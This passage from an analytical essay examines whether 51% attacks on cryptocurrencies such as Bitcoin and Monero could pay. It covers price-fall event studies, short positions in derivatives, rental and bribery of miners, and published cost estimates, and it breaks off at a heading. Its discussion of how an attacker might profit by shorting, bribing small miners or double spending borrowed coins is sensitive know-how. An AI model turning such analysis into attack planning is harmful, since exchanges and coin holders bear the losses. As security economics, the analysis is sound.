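The campaign did not raise Qubic's mining income either. Qubic held back blocks and released them later, a strategy that Eyal and Sirer described for miners with a minority of the computing power. Over the ten periods when it did this most, and the gaps between them, Qubic earned 4.0% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly.

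Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price ranged from 20% below its starting point to 16% above it, and ended 1.0% lower. Qubic's own token lost 43.2% over the same period. Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have wanted publicity, which would count as B, the benefit outside the market. Monero traders were reacting to an alarming claim and some deep reorganisations, and they might have reacted differently to a sustained majority.

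### How large is the typical fall?

Unrelated news also moves a coin's price, so it is hard to learn much from a single attack. Researchers instead use event studies, which estimate how a coin normally moves with the rest of the market and subtract the predicted change from the actual change around the day of the attack. The difference is the abnormal return. Averaging it over many attacks cancels out most of the effect of unrelated news.

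Shanaev, Shuraeva and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks*, applied several versions of this method to 14 attacks on 13 coins and found that prices fell 12% to 15% immediately. The coins included Bitcoin Gold, Verge (attacked twice), MonaCoin and ZenCash, but not Ethereum Classic. Prices had not recovered a week later, according to a summary in The Block's *University researchers*.

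A fall of this size is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a small coin typically moves 8% a day for reasons unrelated to an attack. Averaged over 14 attacks, that random movement shrinks to about 2%. But for a single coin over five days, it grows to about 18%, so neither Ethereum Classic's 21% fall in 2019 nor Bitcoin Gold's 19% gain in 2020 is strong evidence on its own of how attacks affect prices.

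*Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* covers eight attacks, three of which are not in the table above. Its figures work out to falls of about 13% for Horizen (the new name of ZenCash), 22% for Vertcoin and 8% for Feathercoin. Across all eight attacks, the average fall is about 10% and the median about 13%, close to the result of Shanaev and colleagues. This only partly confirms their result, because the two samples share at least three coins. Comparing prices only with bitcoin's also overstates the effect of the attacks if small coins were dropping faster than bitcoin for other reasons.

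Few other researchers have studied the question. *Social Media Perceptions of 51% Attacks on Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2023) reports that its authors knew of only one earlier source covering a substantial number of attacks, the work of Shanaev and colleagues.

Two features of the data could bias the estimates:

- Prices rose abnormally before the attacks. The Block's summary treats this as evidence of pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders push up a price and then sell. A simpler possibility is that a double spender has to buy coins first, which raises the price in a small market. Either way, part of the later fall only reversed the earlier rise, and Δ is smaller than 12% to 15%.
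- The samples contain only attacks that people noticed. Lovejoy's group at MIT built a system that watches many coins continuously and had found more than 40 reorganisations, according to MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *51% Attacks*. Unless somebody observes an attack as it happens, nobody can detect it afterwards, because new copies of the record contain only the winning branch. An attack that nobody notices cannot move the price, so the average over all attacks is probably lower than the published figures. This matters less for Bitcoin, which many more people watch.

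The price drop may also shrink with repeated attacks. Ethereum Classic fell by an estimated 21% after its first attack, 14% after its second and 6% after its third, and Bitcoin Gold fell after its first attack but not after its second. With so few cases, this could be chance, but it could also be because traders had already marked down a coin they knew to be vulnerable. If the drops do shrink, each attack weakens the deterrent against the next one.

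### Would falls like these deter anyone?

Price falls did little to deter the attackers of small coins. The 2018 Bitcoin Gold attacker reportedly rented the mining machines, and so could lose money only on the coins recovered through the double spend. A 12% fall in the price would have cost the attacker about $2.2 million, against proceeds of up to $18.6 million. A double spender's recovered coins are generally worth about as much as the proceeds, so a price fall can cancel the gain only if the coin becomes worthless.

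*Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* also concludes that the market's response is usually too weak to keep participants honest. It puts the block rewards from that attack at $11,447 and the proceeds at $17.5 million. It counts the loss on the block rewards but not on the returned coins, though including both would not change the result.

Specialised machines would not have protected Bitcoin Gold either. At $48 a coin, the reward of 12.5 coins was worth $600 per block. The formula ΔP/r from Budish's model puts the loss from a lasting 12% fall at about $9 million for all miners together, and about $4.5 million for an attacker with half of the machines. Even with the $2.2 million loss on coins added, the attacker would have gained far more than they lost.

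A trader who took a short position just before one of the attacks that Shanaev and colleagues studied would have gained, on average, 12% to 15% of the position's notional size, less costs. The prospect of a price fall is therefore a weak deterrent, because a small fall costs an attacker little and an attacker who has bet on a large one can profit from it.

The same percentage falls would mean much larger losses for Bitcoin. If the price fell by 12% to 15% and stayed there, an attacker with half of the mining machines would lose roughly $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion on them, close to the $1.02 billion that Wang and colleagues thought an attacker could have taken out in January. If the fall lasted only a week, the attacker would lose $8 million to $11 million of income. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on whether the price recovers, and the event studies cover only about a week.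 Over longer periods, Monero and Ethereum Classic recovered, but Bitcoin Gold did not.

### Why Bitcoin might react differently

The largest attacked coin, Bitcoin SV, was worth $2.7 billion, against roughly $900 billion for Bitcoin now. No known theft exceeded 2% of the coin's market value, and exchanges bore most of the losses, so ordinary holders had little reason to sell. Most of the reorganisations ended within a day, and nobody tried to block all payments for weeks. These cases are therefore very weak evidence of how a price would respond to a lasting sabotage attack.

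Because attackers chose their targets, the data are also skewed towards coins that were cheap to attack and attackers who did not need to care about the coin's price. Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic ran on general-purpose graphics cards, and Bitcoin SV ran on machines that earned nearly all their income from mining other coins. An inside attacker on Bitcoin would have billions of dollars at stake, so if one attacked anyway, traders would draw different conclusions about who it was and what might come next.

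Δ could be larger for Bitcoin, because people hold it partly in the belief that nobody can rewrite its record, and an attack would disprove this. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* reports that Ether, a far larger coin than those in the table, fell about 30% within hours in 2016 after a thief exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. The theft was not a majority attack, and no miner had rewritten any payments. But Δ could be smaller if holders expected users and exchanges to stop the attacker quickly.

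Researchers usually measure the effect of an attack by comparing the attacked coin's price with bitcoin's or with the market as a whole. This method would also fail for an attack on bitcoin, because a fall in bitcoin would probably pull other coins down too, leaving no unaffected price for comparison.

Small coins also differ from Bitcoin in having little trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), so attackers could not have made much by betting that the price would fall. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that a year's trading in Bitcoin derivatives is more than a thousand times the cost of the hardware needed for a majority of the mining power.

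Bitcoin has had only two near misses. In July 2014 a mining pool called GHash.IO held more than 51% of the hash rate for a day, according to *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019), but there was no attack for the market to react to. The price fell 25% during the accidental split of March 2013, but everyone involved was trying to repair the network, so traders had no reason to fear another split the next day.

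## Can an attacker profit by betting on a fall in the price?

Hardly anyone could have placed a large bet against the small coins in the previous section, but Bitcoin has large futures and options markets. In March 2026 traders held contracts covering more than $120 billion of bitcoin, and an attacker could take a short position in those markets before making the price fall.

The simplest way to go short is to borrow a bitcoin, sell it for $44,600 and buy one back later for the lender. If the price falls 30%, the replacement costs $31,220 and the trader keeps $13,380. Futures give the same result without borrowing. Two traders agree today on a price for a later date, and the one who agreed to sell gains if the price falls. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price in return for a fee, called the premium, which is the most the buyer can lose.

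In the deterrence inequality, this gain is φΔS, where φ is the share the attacker actually collects. If S is large enough, the attacker gains from the price fall that was supposed to deter them.

The miner in the earlier example has $5 billion of machines and $1 billion of coins, and loses $4.05 billion if the price falls 30% for good. A $15 billion short position would gain $4.5 billion from that fall, leaving the miner with a net profit of $450 million without double spending. If the miner can collect only half of the gain, $2.25 billion, the miner loses $1.8 billion overall.

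Rosenfeld (2014), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, argued that a majority miner who rejects everyone else's blocks would drive the other miners out, and that Bitcoin would either collapse or move to different rules. He concluded that such an attack makes most sense as an attempt to destroy Bitcoin, by someone who wants to protect the existing financial system or to profit from a short position. In 2013, *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* had already listed short positions among the motives of its Goldfinger attacker.

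### How large must the short position be?

Suppose the price falls by less than μ, and leave out double spending, flow cost and punishment. The machines lose ΔK/μ, the coins lose ΔQ and the short position brings in φΔS. Every term contains Δ, so it cancels, and the attack pays if

**φS > K/μ + Q**

In the example the right-hand side is 5/0.4 + 1 = $13.5 billion, whether the price falls by 5% or by 35%. For larger falls the machines have no more value to lose while the short position keeps gaining, so a smaller one is enough:

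| Lasting fall in price | Short position needed if it pays in full | If the attacker collects half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 40% | $13.5bn | $27bn |
| 60% | $9.3bn | $18.7bn |
| 100% | $6bn | $12bn |

An attacker with a short position would gain from the collapse in bitcoin's price that people often cite as a reason not to attack. A larger fall would also bring in more money to cover costs that don't depend on the price, such as bribes.

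A miner who also holds a short position does best if the price falls only briefly. The inequality understates the gain in that case because it applies the same Δ to the machines and the short position. Machines lose much of their value only if the fall lasts, whereas the miner can close the short position at a profit while the price is still low. Suppose the price falls 30% and recovers a month later. At Budish's yearly rate of 50%, machines worth $5 billion earn their owner about $210 million a month after electricity. The miner would lose about $160 million of that instead of $3.75 billion, and half of the gain on a $15 billion short position would be about 14 times the $160 million.

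### Miners who have hedged

Miners can have short positions for ordinary reasons. They earn bitcoin but pay for electricity and loans in dollars, so a cautious miner may hedge by selling futures on the coins it expects to mine, which fixes their price in advance.

Hedging against a price fall weakens or removes the deterrent against attacking. If the miner in the example has a $13.5 billion short position that pays in full, a price fall costs it nothing. The hedge alone gives it no reason to attack, but any double spend, bribe or political aim would now be enough. With a $10 billion short position, the smallest profitable double spend falls from $4.05 billion to $1.05 billion.

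Hedging on that scale would be unusual. On present figures, half of all mining machines are worth about $3.5 billion by Budish's formula, and a small change in the bitcoin price changes their value by as many dollars as it would change the value of $8.75 billion of bitcoin (3.5/0.4). Their owner mines about 82,000 coins a year, worth $3.7 billion. Selling one year's output in advance would remove about 42% of the deterrent that comes from owning the machines, and removing all of it would take nearly two and a half years' output. Still, an outsider couldn't tell a saboteur's bet from a miner's hedge, and nobody would be surprised to see a miner selling futures.

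### The case that an attack would pay

Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in *Options and Futures Imperil Bitcoin's Security* (2024) that derivatives make a majority attack profitable. They estimated that the hardware for a majority would cost $6.77 billion at the prices of the time. The estimate leaves out electricity, but they say that doubling it would not change their conclusion. Rosenthal quotes them at length in *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025) but disagrees with them.

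*Bitcoin Security*, a blog post last updated in September 2026, also describes a cheaper and slower attack. It reports that an attacker with 30% of the hash rate would have a better than 95% chance of reversing six blocks within 34 days, at a cost of about $2.9 billion. An outsider has to add 43% of the old hash rate to hold 30% of the enlarged network, and 43% of $6.77 billion is $2.9 billion. Most secret branches would fail, but the attacker can keep starting new ones.

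The 34 days look too long. Rosenfeld calculates that an attacker with 30% of the hash rate, who starts with one block already mined, has a 15.6% chance of overtaking a payment with six confirmations. Each attempt would take a few hours. The attacker would need about six attempts on average, or roughly a day, and would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in eighteen attempts. Farokhnia and Goharshady may have used a stricter definition of success. A shorter attack would be harder to notice and would leave less time for a short position to go wrong.

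A bigger weakness is the assumption that reversing six blocks would very likely crash the price. Qubic reversed six Monero blocks in August 2025, and two months later Monero's price was 1% lower than at the start of August. Bitcoin's holders might react more strongly, but reversing an hour of payments once is a much smaller shock than a lasting majority attack.

Duke finance professor Campbell Harvey made a similar estimate in *Gold and Bitcoin* (2025). Soleimani's *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) gives his figures as $4.6 billion for hardware, $1.34 billion for data centres and $130 million a week for electricity, so a week-long attack would cost about $6.1 billion.

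Harvey's hardware figure of $4.6 billion seems low. Three months later, Rosenthal put the price of leading machines at $14.11 per terahash per second (a trillion guesses per second). At that price, $4.6 billion buys 326 EH/s, or 29% of Rosenthal's figure of 1,120 EH/s for the whole network. An outsider needs more hash rate than the existing network has, so Harvey's estimate works only if machines cost less than a third of Rosenthal's price. Matching the present network of about 1,038 EH/s would cost $14.6 billion at that price. Farokhnia and Goharshady's estimate gives about the same total when scaled up for the hash rate, which has roughly doubled since their calculation.

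*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* gives a far lower cost, because its attacker bribes small miners, who each bear little of the damage, instead of buying machines. Rewriting about a day of blocks would cost at most 1,942 block rewards on average, which was $310 million in 2023 and would be about $270 million now. In the worst case the cost could reach $60 billion, though the paper suggests that the attacker might be able to insure against it.

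The same paper describes a way to profit from a short position without a fall in the price. The attacker borrows bitcoin and sells it, then buys the same number of coins, sells those, and reverses that last payment with the attack. The recovered coins go back to the lender, and the attacker keeps the money from the first sale. This is a double spend with borrowed coins, so it belongs in V, and the exchange that bought the coins bears the loss.

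### How much can anyone bet?

Farokhnia and Goharshady compare the cost of hardware with a year's trading volume in bitcoin derivatives, which is more than a thousand times larger. But trading volume is a poor measure of how much an attacker can win. Two traders who pass the same $1 million contract back and forth 50 times add $50 million to the volume but leave only a $1 million position. Open interest, the value of the contracts outstanding, is a better measure.

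| Market | Open interest | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bitcoin futures | about $50bn | mid-March 2026 |
| Futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) | under $20bn at its peak | 2025 |
| All bitcoin options | about $73bn | mid-March 2026 |
| Options on BlackRock's bitcoin fund, IBIT | about $38bn, if their share was still 52% | mid-March 2026 |
| Options on Deribit and other exchanges | about $35bn, on the same assumption | mid-March 2026 |

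The March totals come from Cryptohopper, which uses data from the analytics firm Checkonchain, and the 52% comes from Bitfinex's *The Rise of Bitcoin Options*. IBIT is a fund that holds bitcoin and trades on the US stock market, and Deribit is an exchange that specialises in crypto options. The futures total probably includes perpetual contracts, futures that never expire. FalconX's *Inside the Crypto Options Boom* counts perpetual and dated futures together and found that their combined total was about as large as the options market when options approached $80 billion.

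The dollar figures are probably lower today even if the number of contracts has not changed, because bitcoin cost $95,000 in January and now costs less than half that. They can also grow quickly. Options on IBIT did not exist before 19 November 2024, and their open interest peaked at $53.3 billion on 9 October 2025, according to Kaiko's *MerQube Measuring Risk in Crypto Options*. It grew by about $10 billion in the few weeks before the peak.

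Open interest is not a strict limit on an attacker, because new short positions add to it as long as somebody takes the other side. But a $15 billion position would be 12% of the whole market in March, and more than a quarter of all futures. Morningstar's *Gold vs. Bitcoin* reports Harvey's estimate that selling 100,000 bitcoin, then worth $11.8 billion, could lower the price by 25%. A $15 billion short position now covers about 336,000 bitcoin. Selling derivatives is not quite the same as selling coins, but traders who buy them from the attacker often protect themselves by selling bitcoin. The attacker would therefore push the price down while still building the position, and get worse and worse terms.

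### Could an outsider get the machines?

Rosenthal, usually a critic of Bitcoin, thinks that Farokhnia and Goharshady's attack would work in theory but fail in practice. An outsider would need about 482 EH/s of new machines to hold 30% of the network once those machines were added. Bitmain makes an estimated 82% of all mining machines, and the network had grown by about 24 EH/s a month over three years. Rosenthal assumes that the attacker could buy only the part of Bitmain's output that made the network grow, about 20 EH/s a month. At that pace, collecting the machines would take two years, and other miners would notice that the network had stopped growing.

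The machines would cost $6.8 billion, plus $340 million in interest. Rosenthal adds $516 million for running them, but at his own rate of seven cents per terahash per second per day, running them for 34 days would cost $1.15 billion. This correction raises the total from $7.66 billion to about $8.3 billion. He also estimates the attacker would need 9.5 gigawatts of electricity and $27 billion of data centres, which could later serve AI companies.

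Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look. The 9.5 gigawatts are 43% of what the existing network uses, including its old machines, and new S21 XPs would need about 6.5. The $27 billion is the price of buildings for AI chips, and ASICs run in much cheaper sheds. Machines may also be easier to get, because the network has shrunk since Rosenthal wrote and Bitmain, no longer supplying its growth, may have spare capacity. But 6.5 gigawatts is still a huge amount of power to find without raising suspicion, and an attacker who needs a true majority has to bring more than twice as many machines.

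An insider already has machines and power. Rosenthal considers a miner with 30% of the hash rate who mines in secret for up to 34 days. If the attack fails, the miner loses 4,590 bitcoin of income, worth about $425 million at the time. Rosenthal adds $1.5 billion for a 20% fall in price that lasts a year, for a total of almost $2 billion. The $1.5 billion seems too high, because the miner would earn about 49,000 bitcoin a year, and a fifth of that is 9,900, not the 15,750 he uses. The corrected total is about $1.3 billion.

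Other miners could see that this machinery was missing, because the hash rate would drop by 30%. The largest drop in the year before Rosenthal wrote was 16%. But after one day, the network would have found about 101 blocks instead of 144. Luck alone would be unlikely to cause that shortfall, but something innocent such as a power cut could. If the attack takes a day rather than a month, people may not work out what is happening in time.

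### Would the short position survive until the attack?

Most crypto exchanges let traders borrow heavily. With ten times leverage, a trader puts up $1 billion of collateral for a $10 billion short position. If the price rises by 8%, the position loses $800 million, leaving only a fifth of the collateral. The exchange may then liquidate the position, which means closing it and keeping what remains. This could happen to an attacker just before the attack succeeds. Rosenthal calculated that if a trader had opened a short position with ten times leverage on the first day of each month of 2025, nine of the 12 positions would have been liquidated within the month.

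An attacker can reduce this risk by borrowing less. With twice leverage, the position could survive a rise of more than 40%, but a $15 billion position would then tie up $7.5 billion. Rosenthal assumes ten times leverage because he wants the attacker to have a 95% chance of earning double a $7.5 billion cost, even if the price falls only 20%. That takes a short position of about $83 billion, 148% of the highest open interest he found for the previous year. Breaking even would take $37.5 billion if the price fell 20%, or $15 billion if it halved. The insider would need $6.7 billion to break even on the corrected cost, if the position paid in full.

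Options avoid liquidation, because the buyer pays the whole premium at the start. Rosenthal mentions them but bases his objections on perpetual contracts. By a common rule of thumb, though, an option to sell at today's price within a month costs about 7% of the value of the coins if bitcoin's volatility is 60% a year. For the miner in the example, options on $15 billion of coins would cost about $1 billion and gain $4.5 billion in a 30% fall. The remaining $3.5 billion would no longer cover the loss on machines and coins. To break even, the miner would need options on about $17.6 billion of coins. If the attack fails or comes after the options expire, the miner loses the premium.

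### Would the exchanges pay?

On an exchange for perpetual contracts, winners get their money from losers. When the price drops sharply, traders who bet on a rise run out of collateral, and the exchange uses an insurance fund to cover their remaining losses. If the fund is too small, the exchange can close part of the winners' positions early, which is called automatic deleveraging. In an example by the writer Patrick McKenzie, which Rosenthal quotes, a trader with four times leverage expects to earn 80% on a 20% price move, but the exchange cuts the position in half and the trader earns 40%.

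In October 2025 exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in various coins and reduced the positions of many traders who were winning. Rosenthal considers it nearly certain that a successful attacker would lose most of the winnings through such reductions.

He is probably right about offshore exchanges. Wang and colleagues estimate that their insurance funds total about $2.4 billion. Regulated markets are more likely to pay, since contracts on the CME and options on IBIT settle through clearing houses backed by a group of large financial firms. But customers must identify themselves in these markets, so an attacker who collected billions there would be easy to find and prosecute.

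### How market makers might react

Wang and colleagues (2026) model why the attacker can't build a large position. They estimate that the attack would cost $24.1 billion and bring in $1.02 billion, so the attacker would get back about four cents per dollar spent.

The model covers market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at all times and earn the small difference between the two prices. They lose money when they trade with someone who knows something they don't. A market maker who keeps buying bitcoin from an attacker will own a lot of it when the attack becomes public.

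The attacker moves first and chooses how much to sell. The market makers see large sales, price swings and rising open interest, and revise their estimate of the chance that an attack is coming. Until this reaches 15%, they trade as usual. Above that, they offer only a fraction of their usual amount:

**fraction = e^(−4.2 × (estimated chance − 0.15))**

To illustrate with an invented signal, suppose market makers start with a 5% estimate of the chance of an attack, and each hour of heavy selling is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. After one hour their estimate is 14%, and they trade as before. After two hours it is 32%, and they offer about half as much as before. After three hours it is 59%, above the 50% at which trading freezes in the model. Knowing this, the attacker chooses a smaller position than they would in a market that didn't react.

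Wang and colleagues also run 10,000 simulations of a week of trading between an attacker, market makers and ordinary traders. The market makers' estimate typically goes from 5% to 95% within 80 minutes, and the median attacker gets away with $0.89 billion. In real data from 2020 to 2025, they find that open interest never rose by more than $5.1 billion in a week. An attacker who built a $15.3 billion position in a week would raise it by three times as much.

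The mechanism is plausible, since market makers do retreat when they suspect that a seller knows something they don't. The 80-minute figure is much less certain. Wang and colleagues used data from the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 to set how quickly market makers withdraw, then compared the model with the same event. They acknowledge that this is circular and that FTX was a different kind of crisis.

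The starting estimate of 5% is also very high for something that has never happened to Bitcoin. If the market makers in the illustration started at one chance in 10,000, they would need nine hours of heavy selling instead of three for their estimate to pass 50%, but the outcome wouldn't change much. They also don't have to suspect a majority attack, because a seller who knows that a big exchange is about to fail is just as dangerous to them.

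Building the position slowly would help the attacker more. Wang and colleagues reply that a slow buildup is visible for longer, and that the chance of detection passes 95% within 30 days. That figure corresponds to a 9.5% chance of detection each day, if the days are independent. But any fixed daily chance becomes near certainty over enough time, even for an honest trader with a large hedge. A miner who sold futures every month for a year would not look unusual, and may never raise much suspicion.

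### What is in the $24.1 billion?

The proceeds are small next to the estimated cost of $24.1 billion, so whether the attack is profitable depends heavily on that estimate. Wang and colleagues describe it as hardware plus energy and don't break it down. It covers about 1.4 million current machines, or roughly $17,200 each. At Rosenthal's price, from nine days before the date of their estimate, a machine like the S21 XP costs about $3,800, so all of them together would cost $5.4 billion.

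Electricity can't explain the rest. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the 5.2 to 6.7 gigawatts in the paper cost $6 million to $8 million a day, so it would take more than six years to get from $5.4 billion to $24.1 billion. A markup like the one in the 2017–2018 boom could explain the 4.5-fold difference, but the paper doesn't say it applied one. The $24.1 billion may also be left over from an older calculation, since the paper says an update lowered its earlier estimates of the power and the number of machines.

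The paper also underestimates the hash rate an outside attacker would need. The 1.4 million machines provide 382 EH/s, which is enough for an inside attacker, who doesn't have to buy anything, but only about half of what an outsider needs. The paper's estimate of 750 EH/s for the whole network is low too, since Rosenthal put it at about 1,120 EH/s at almost the same time. Matching 1,120 EH/s would cost $15.8 billion at his price, so $24.1 billion is too high for the 1.4 million machines but not absurd for an outsider who has to pay a markup.

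The simulation depends on the same number. Its attacker aims for a position of $4 billion, and a short position can't gain more than its notional size even if bitcoin becomes worthless. None of the 10,000 runs could have made back $24.1 billion, so the inputs guaranteed that none would be profitable. The $15.3 billion position that the paper uses as the scale of a real attack is also too small to make back that amount.

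| Estimate | Attacker | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BDoS* (March 2020) | outsider matching 120 EH/s | $5.1bn for machines, $5.2m a day to run them |
| *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) | outsider bribing miners | $0.3bn on average |
| Farokhnia and Goharshady (2024) | outsider with a majority | $6.8bn for machines |
| Farokhnia and Goharshady (2024) | outsider with 30% | $2.9bn for machines |
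| Harvey (2025) | outsider, for one week | $6.1bn |
| Rosenthal (2025), corrected | outsider with 30% | $8.3bn, without data centres |
| Rosenthal (2025), corrected | insider with 30% | $1.3bn |
| Wang and colleagues (January 2026) | 382 EH/s | $24.1bn |
| Present network at $14.11 per terahash per second | outsider matching 1,038 EH/s | $14.6bn for machines |

Compared with the oldest estimate, from *BDoS* (2019), the cost of machines has grown much less than the hash rate. The hash rate is almost nine times what it was in March 2020, but a terahash per second costs a third as much, so the machines cost about three times as much in total.

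### Are the proceeds really $1 billion?

Wang and colleagues cap what an attacker could take out of each kind of market: $1.02 billion from derivatives on crypto exchanges, $2.1 billion from CME futures, $3.5 billion from bitcoin funds, $0.5 billion from private dealers and $0.08 billion from decentralised exchanges. These caps add up to $7.2 billion, but the paper's cap for all markets together is $1.02 billion, or $1.4 billion on optimistic assumptions, because one of its formulas takes the smallest of the main caps instead of adding them up.

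That would be right if using one market closed the others. This is partly true, since the same firms trade in several markets and would retreat from all of them. But another formula in the paper adds the markets together and subtracts only 10% for the difficulty of coordinating them, which would give $6.5 billion. The list also omits options on IBIT, one of the largest markets.

Whether an outsider would profit from an attack then depends on which cost estimate is right. Proceeds of $6.5 billion to $7.2 billion are far below the $24.1 billion estimate, and below the $14.6 billion it would take to match the present network. They are above Harvey's estimate of $6.1 billion and more than double the $2.9 billion estimate for a 30% attacker. The lower estimates are weaker, so an outsider who buys machines would probably lose money even with generous proceeds, unless the machines kept much of their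 value.

The outcome is less clear for an insider. In January, when bitcoin cost $95,000, a lasting 30% fall would have cost the owner of half of all machines about $5.6 billion by Budish's formula. The paper's $1.02 billion would have covered less than a fifth of that, and the $3.6 billion from its most favourable scenario for the attacker about two thirds, but $6.5 billion would have more than covered it. At the present price, the same owner would lose about $2.6 billion. To offset this, they would need a short position of $8.75 billion that pays in full or $17.5 billion that pays half. Market makers would probably notice a position that large if it appeared within days. A miner who built it over a year as a hedge would have a better chance, especially if the price recovered after the attack.

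All of these comparisons assume that the attacker owns the machines. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024) describes a "shorting attack", in which the attacker places the bet and then disrupts the network, and concludes that the profit falls as the hash rate rises, because control of the network costs more. But somebody who already directs other people's machines doesn't pay that cost. If they have no machines or coins of their own at risk, K and Q are zero, and a $500 million short position that paid out only half of its gain would still bring in $75 million from a 30% fall.

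## What if the people who control the machines do not own them?

An attacker could control machines that other people own by renting them, bribing the owners, or running the pool the owners have joined. The owners would then bear the loss on the machines.

### Renting machines

On a rental marketplace, an owner rents out a mining machine's computing power for a few hours or days, and the renter decides what the machine works on.

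An owner who knew that a renter planned to attack the network should refuse. An Antminer S21 XP currently earns about $5.14 a day before electricity. The computer scientist Joseph Bonneau found around 2016 that rental services charged up to 3% more than a machine would earn by mining, which today would be at most about 15 cents a day. By Budish's formula, the machine is worth about $1,800 and would lose about $1,370 of that if bitcoin's price fell 30% and stayed there.

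But the owner loses the $1,370 whether or not their machine takes part. Refusing only helps if the attack would fail without that one machine. If the chance of that is below about one in 9,000, the 15 cents is worth more to the owner than refusing. There are millions of machines, so the chance is far smaller for someone who owns a handful. Many owners would also never face the choice, since a marketplace doesn't ask renters about their plans.

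Bitcoin's main protection against renters is that so little mining power is available to rent. Wang and colleagues found 2 to 3 petahashes per second. A 2026 count by Simple Mining suggests about 3 exahashes per second (EH/s), based on the 0.33% of a week's blocks that were tagged by the marketplace NiceHash. That is about a thousand times as much, so the two figures probably measure different things. The count is also rough, because it rests on about three blocks and renters can point machines at other pools, where the blocks carry a different tag. Still, a renter who wanted a majority would need about 520 EH/s, some 175 times the larger figure. Renting has provided enough power to attack only much smaller coins, such as Bitcoin Gold.

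### Paying miners to attack

An attacker could also approach owners who have not put their machines up for rent. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) credits Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed description of such bribes, in 2016. He considered three ways to pay them:

- Direct payment. The attacker pays owners to work on blocks of the attacker's choosing. Neither side can enforce the deal, because a miner can take the money and mine honestly.
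- A pool that pays too much. The attacker runs a mining pool that pays, say, 3% more than its members would earn elsewhere. Pools already measure each member's work by counting near misses, guesses that almost meet the target, so the attacker pays only for work actually done. Members can start small and see whether the money arrives.
- Money on the rival branch. The attacker leaves coins on the secret branch for whoever finds its next blocks. These coins are worthless if the branch loses, so miners bear the risk and would want a larger bribe. Most miners' software would also ignore the branch.

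In Bonneau's simplest model, the attacker pays only the premium. With a 3% premium and the present reward, reversing six blocks would cost about $25,000. But the miners who found those blocks would lose $840,000 and could offer their own bribes to keep the public chain ahead. The victim of the double spend could offer up to the whole amount at stake, which would leave the attacker no profit. Bonneau disliked this defence because everyone who receives a large payment would have to watch for attacks and be ready to pay miners for protection.

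He argued that the usual case for Bitcoin's safety assumes a majority miner with future income to protect, while a briber's majority lasts only as long as the bribes. He also saw a tragedy of the commons, in which all miners benefit from Bitcoin's reputation, but each earns more by joining the overpaying pool. He did not claim that the attack was practical in 2016.

The later *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) addresses the trust problem with smart contracts, blockchain programs that can pay a bribe automatically once a miner has done the work. Its open questions include how an attacker would best build up to a majority.

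### Renting, building, bribing or buying out

*Hostile Blockchain Takeovers* (Bonneau, 2018) compared the ways an attacker who simply wants to disrupt the system could take control. A few months later, Coinigy's *Crypto War Games* updated some of its figures for a hash rate that had grown about 3.5 times. The last column uses the present reward and hash rate.

| Method | What the attacker pays for | Coinigy, July 2018 | Present figure |
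| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | ordinary cloud processors by the hour | $52 million an hour, if 65 million processors were available | not available in such numbers |
| Build | new ASICs | $961 million | $14.6 billion at Rosenthal's price |
| Bribe | a premium to existing miners | no estimate | about $270 million in Newman's model, explained below |
| Buy out | half of the existing machines | no estimate | about $3.5 billion by Budish's formula |

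Coinigy's figure for building covers only about half of the machines that a newcomer needs.

Bonneau argued that if an attacker can credibly commit to buying half of all capacity and using it to destroy the system, owners will rush to sell, because those who hold out will be left with worthless machines. Suppose an owner's machines are worth $7 million and the attacker offers $1 million. The owner should sell only if the chance that the buyout succeeds without them is above six in seven. If most owners expect the others to refuse, they all refuse and the attacker gets nothing, but if most expect the others to sell, the attacker can buy half of all capacity for a seventh of what it is worth. A higher offer makes a successful buyout easier, because owners need less confidence that it will succeed before they should sell. At $6 million, a chance above one in seven is enough.

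### Why small miners are cheap to bribe

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* takes Bonneau's idea further. Its author, Stephen Newman, starts from the choice that faces a single small miner. Let U be the value of the miner's future income and u the much smaller income from mining honestly while the attack lasts. He assumes that a successful attack makes bitcoin worthless and a failed one does no harm. Before any bribe, the miner ends up with:

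| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miner joins | 0 | U |
| Miner refuses | u | U + u |

Joining costs the miner u whether or not the attack succeeds. The large loss, U, depends on whether it succeeds, and a small miner has little influence over that. If joining raises the chance of success by ε, it adds at most u + εU to the miner's expected loss, so a bribe slightly above that is enough to make joining worthwhile.

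Suppose 1,000 miners own equal shares of all the machines, which are worth $7 billion. Each owns $7 million of machines and earns about $20,000 a day before electricity costs. The attacker needs 501 miners to join. A miner's choice decides the outcome only if exactly 500 of the other 999 join, and how likely that seems depends on what the miner expects the others to do.

| What the miner expects | Chance that this miner decides the outcome | Expected loss on machines | Total for 501 miners |
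| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 40% of the others will join | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| Any number of others is equally likely | 0.1% | $7,000 | $3.5 million |
| Each of the others tosses a fair coin | 2.5% | $177,000 | $89 million |
| About 60% of the others will join | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| *One owner of half the machines, for comparison* | 100% | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

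The attacker would also have to replace the 501 miners' lost income, about $10 million a day in total. A single owner of half the machines would want $3.5 billion for the same attack, because that owner alone decides whether it happens.

The second row matches Newman's rule of thumb that a miner's chance of deciding the outcome roughly equals its share of the hash rate. Under this rule, a miner ten times as large has ten times as much to lose and is ten times as likely to decide the outcome, so it needs a bribe 100 times as large. Concentrated ownership therefore protects Bitcoin against bribery by making it more expensive.

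### Newman's estimate for Bitcoin

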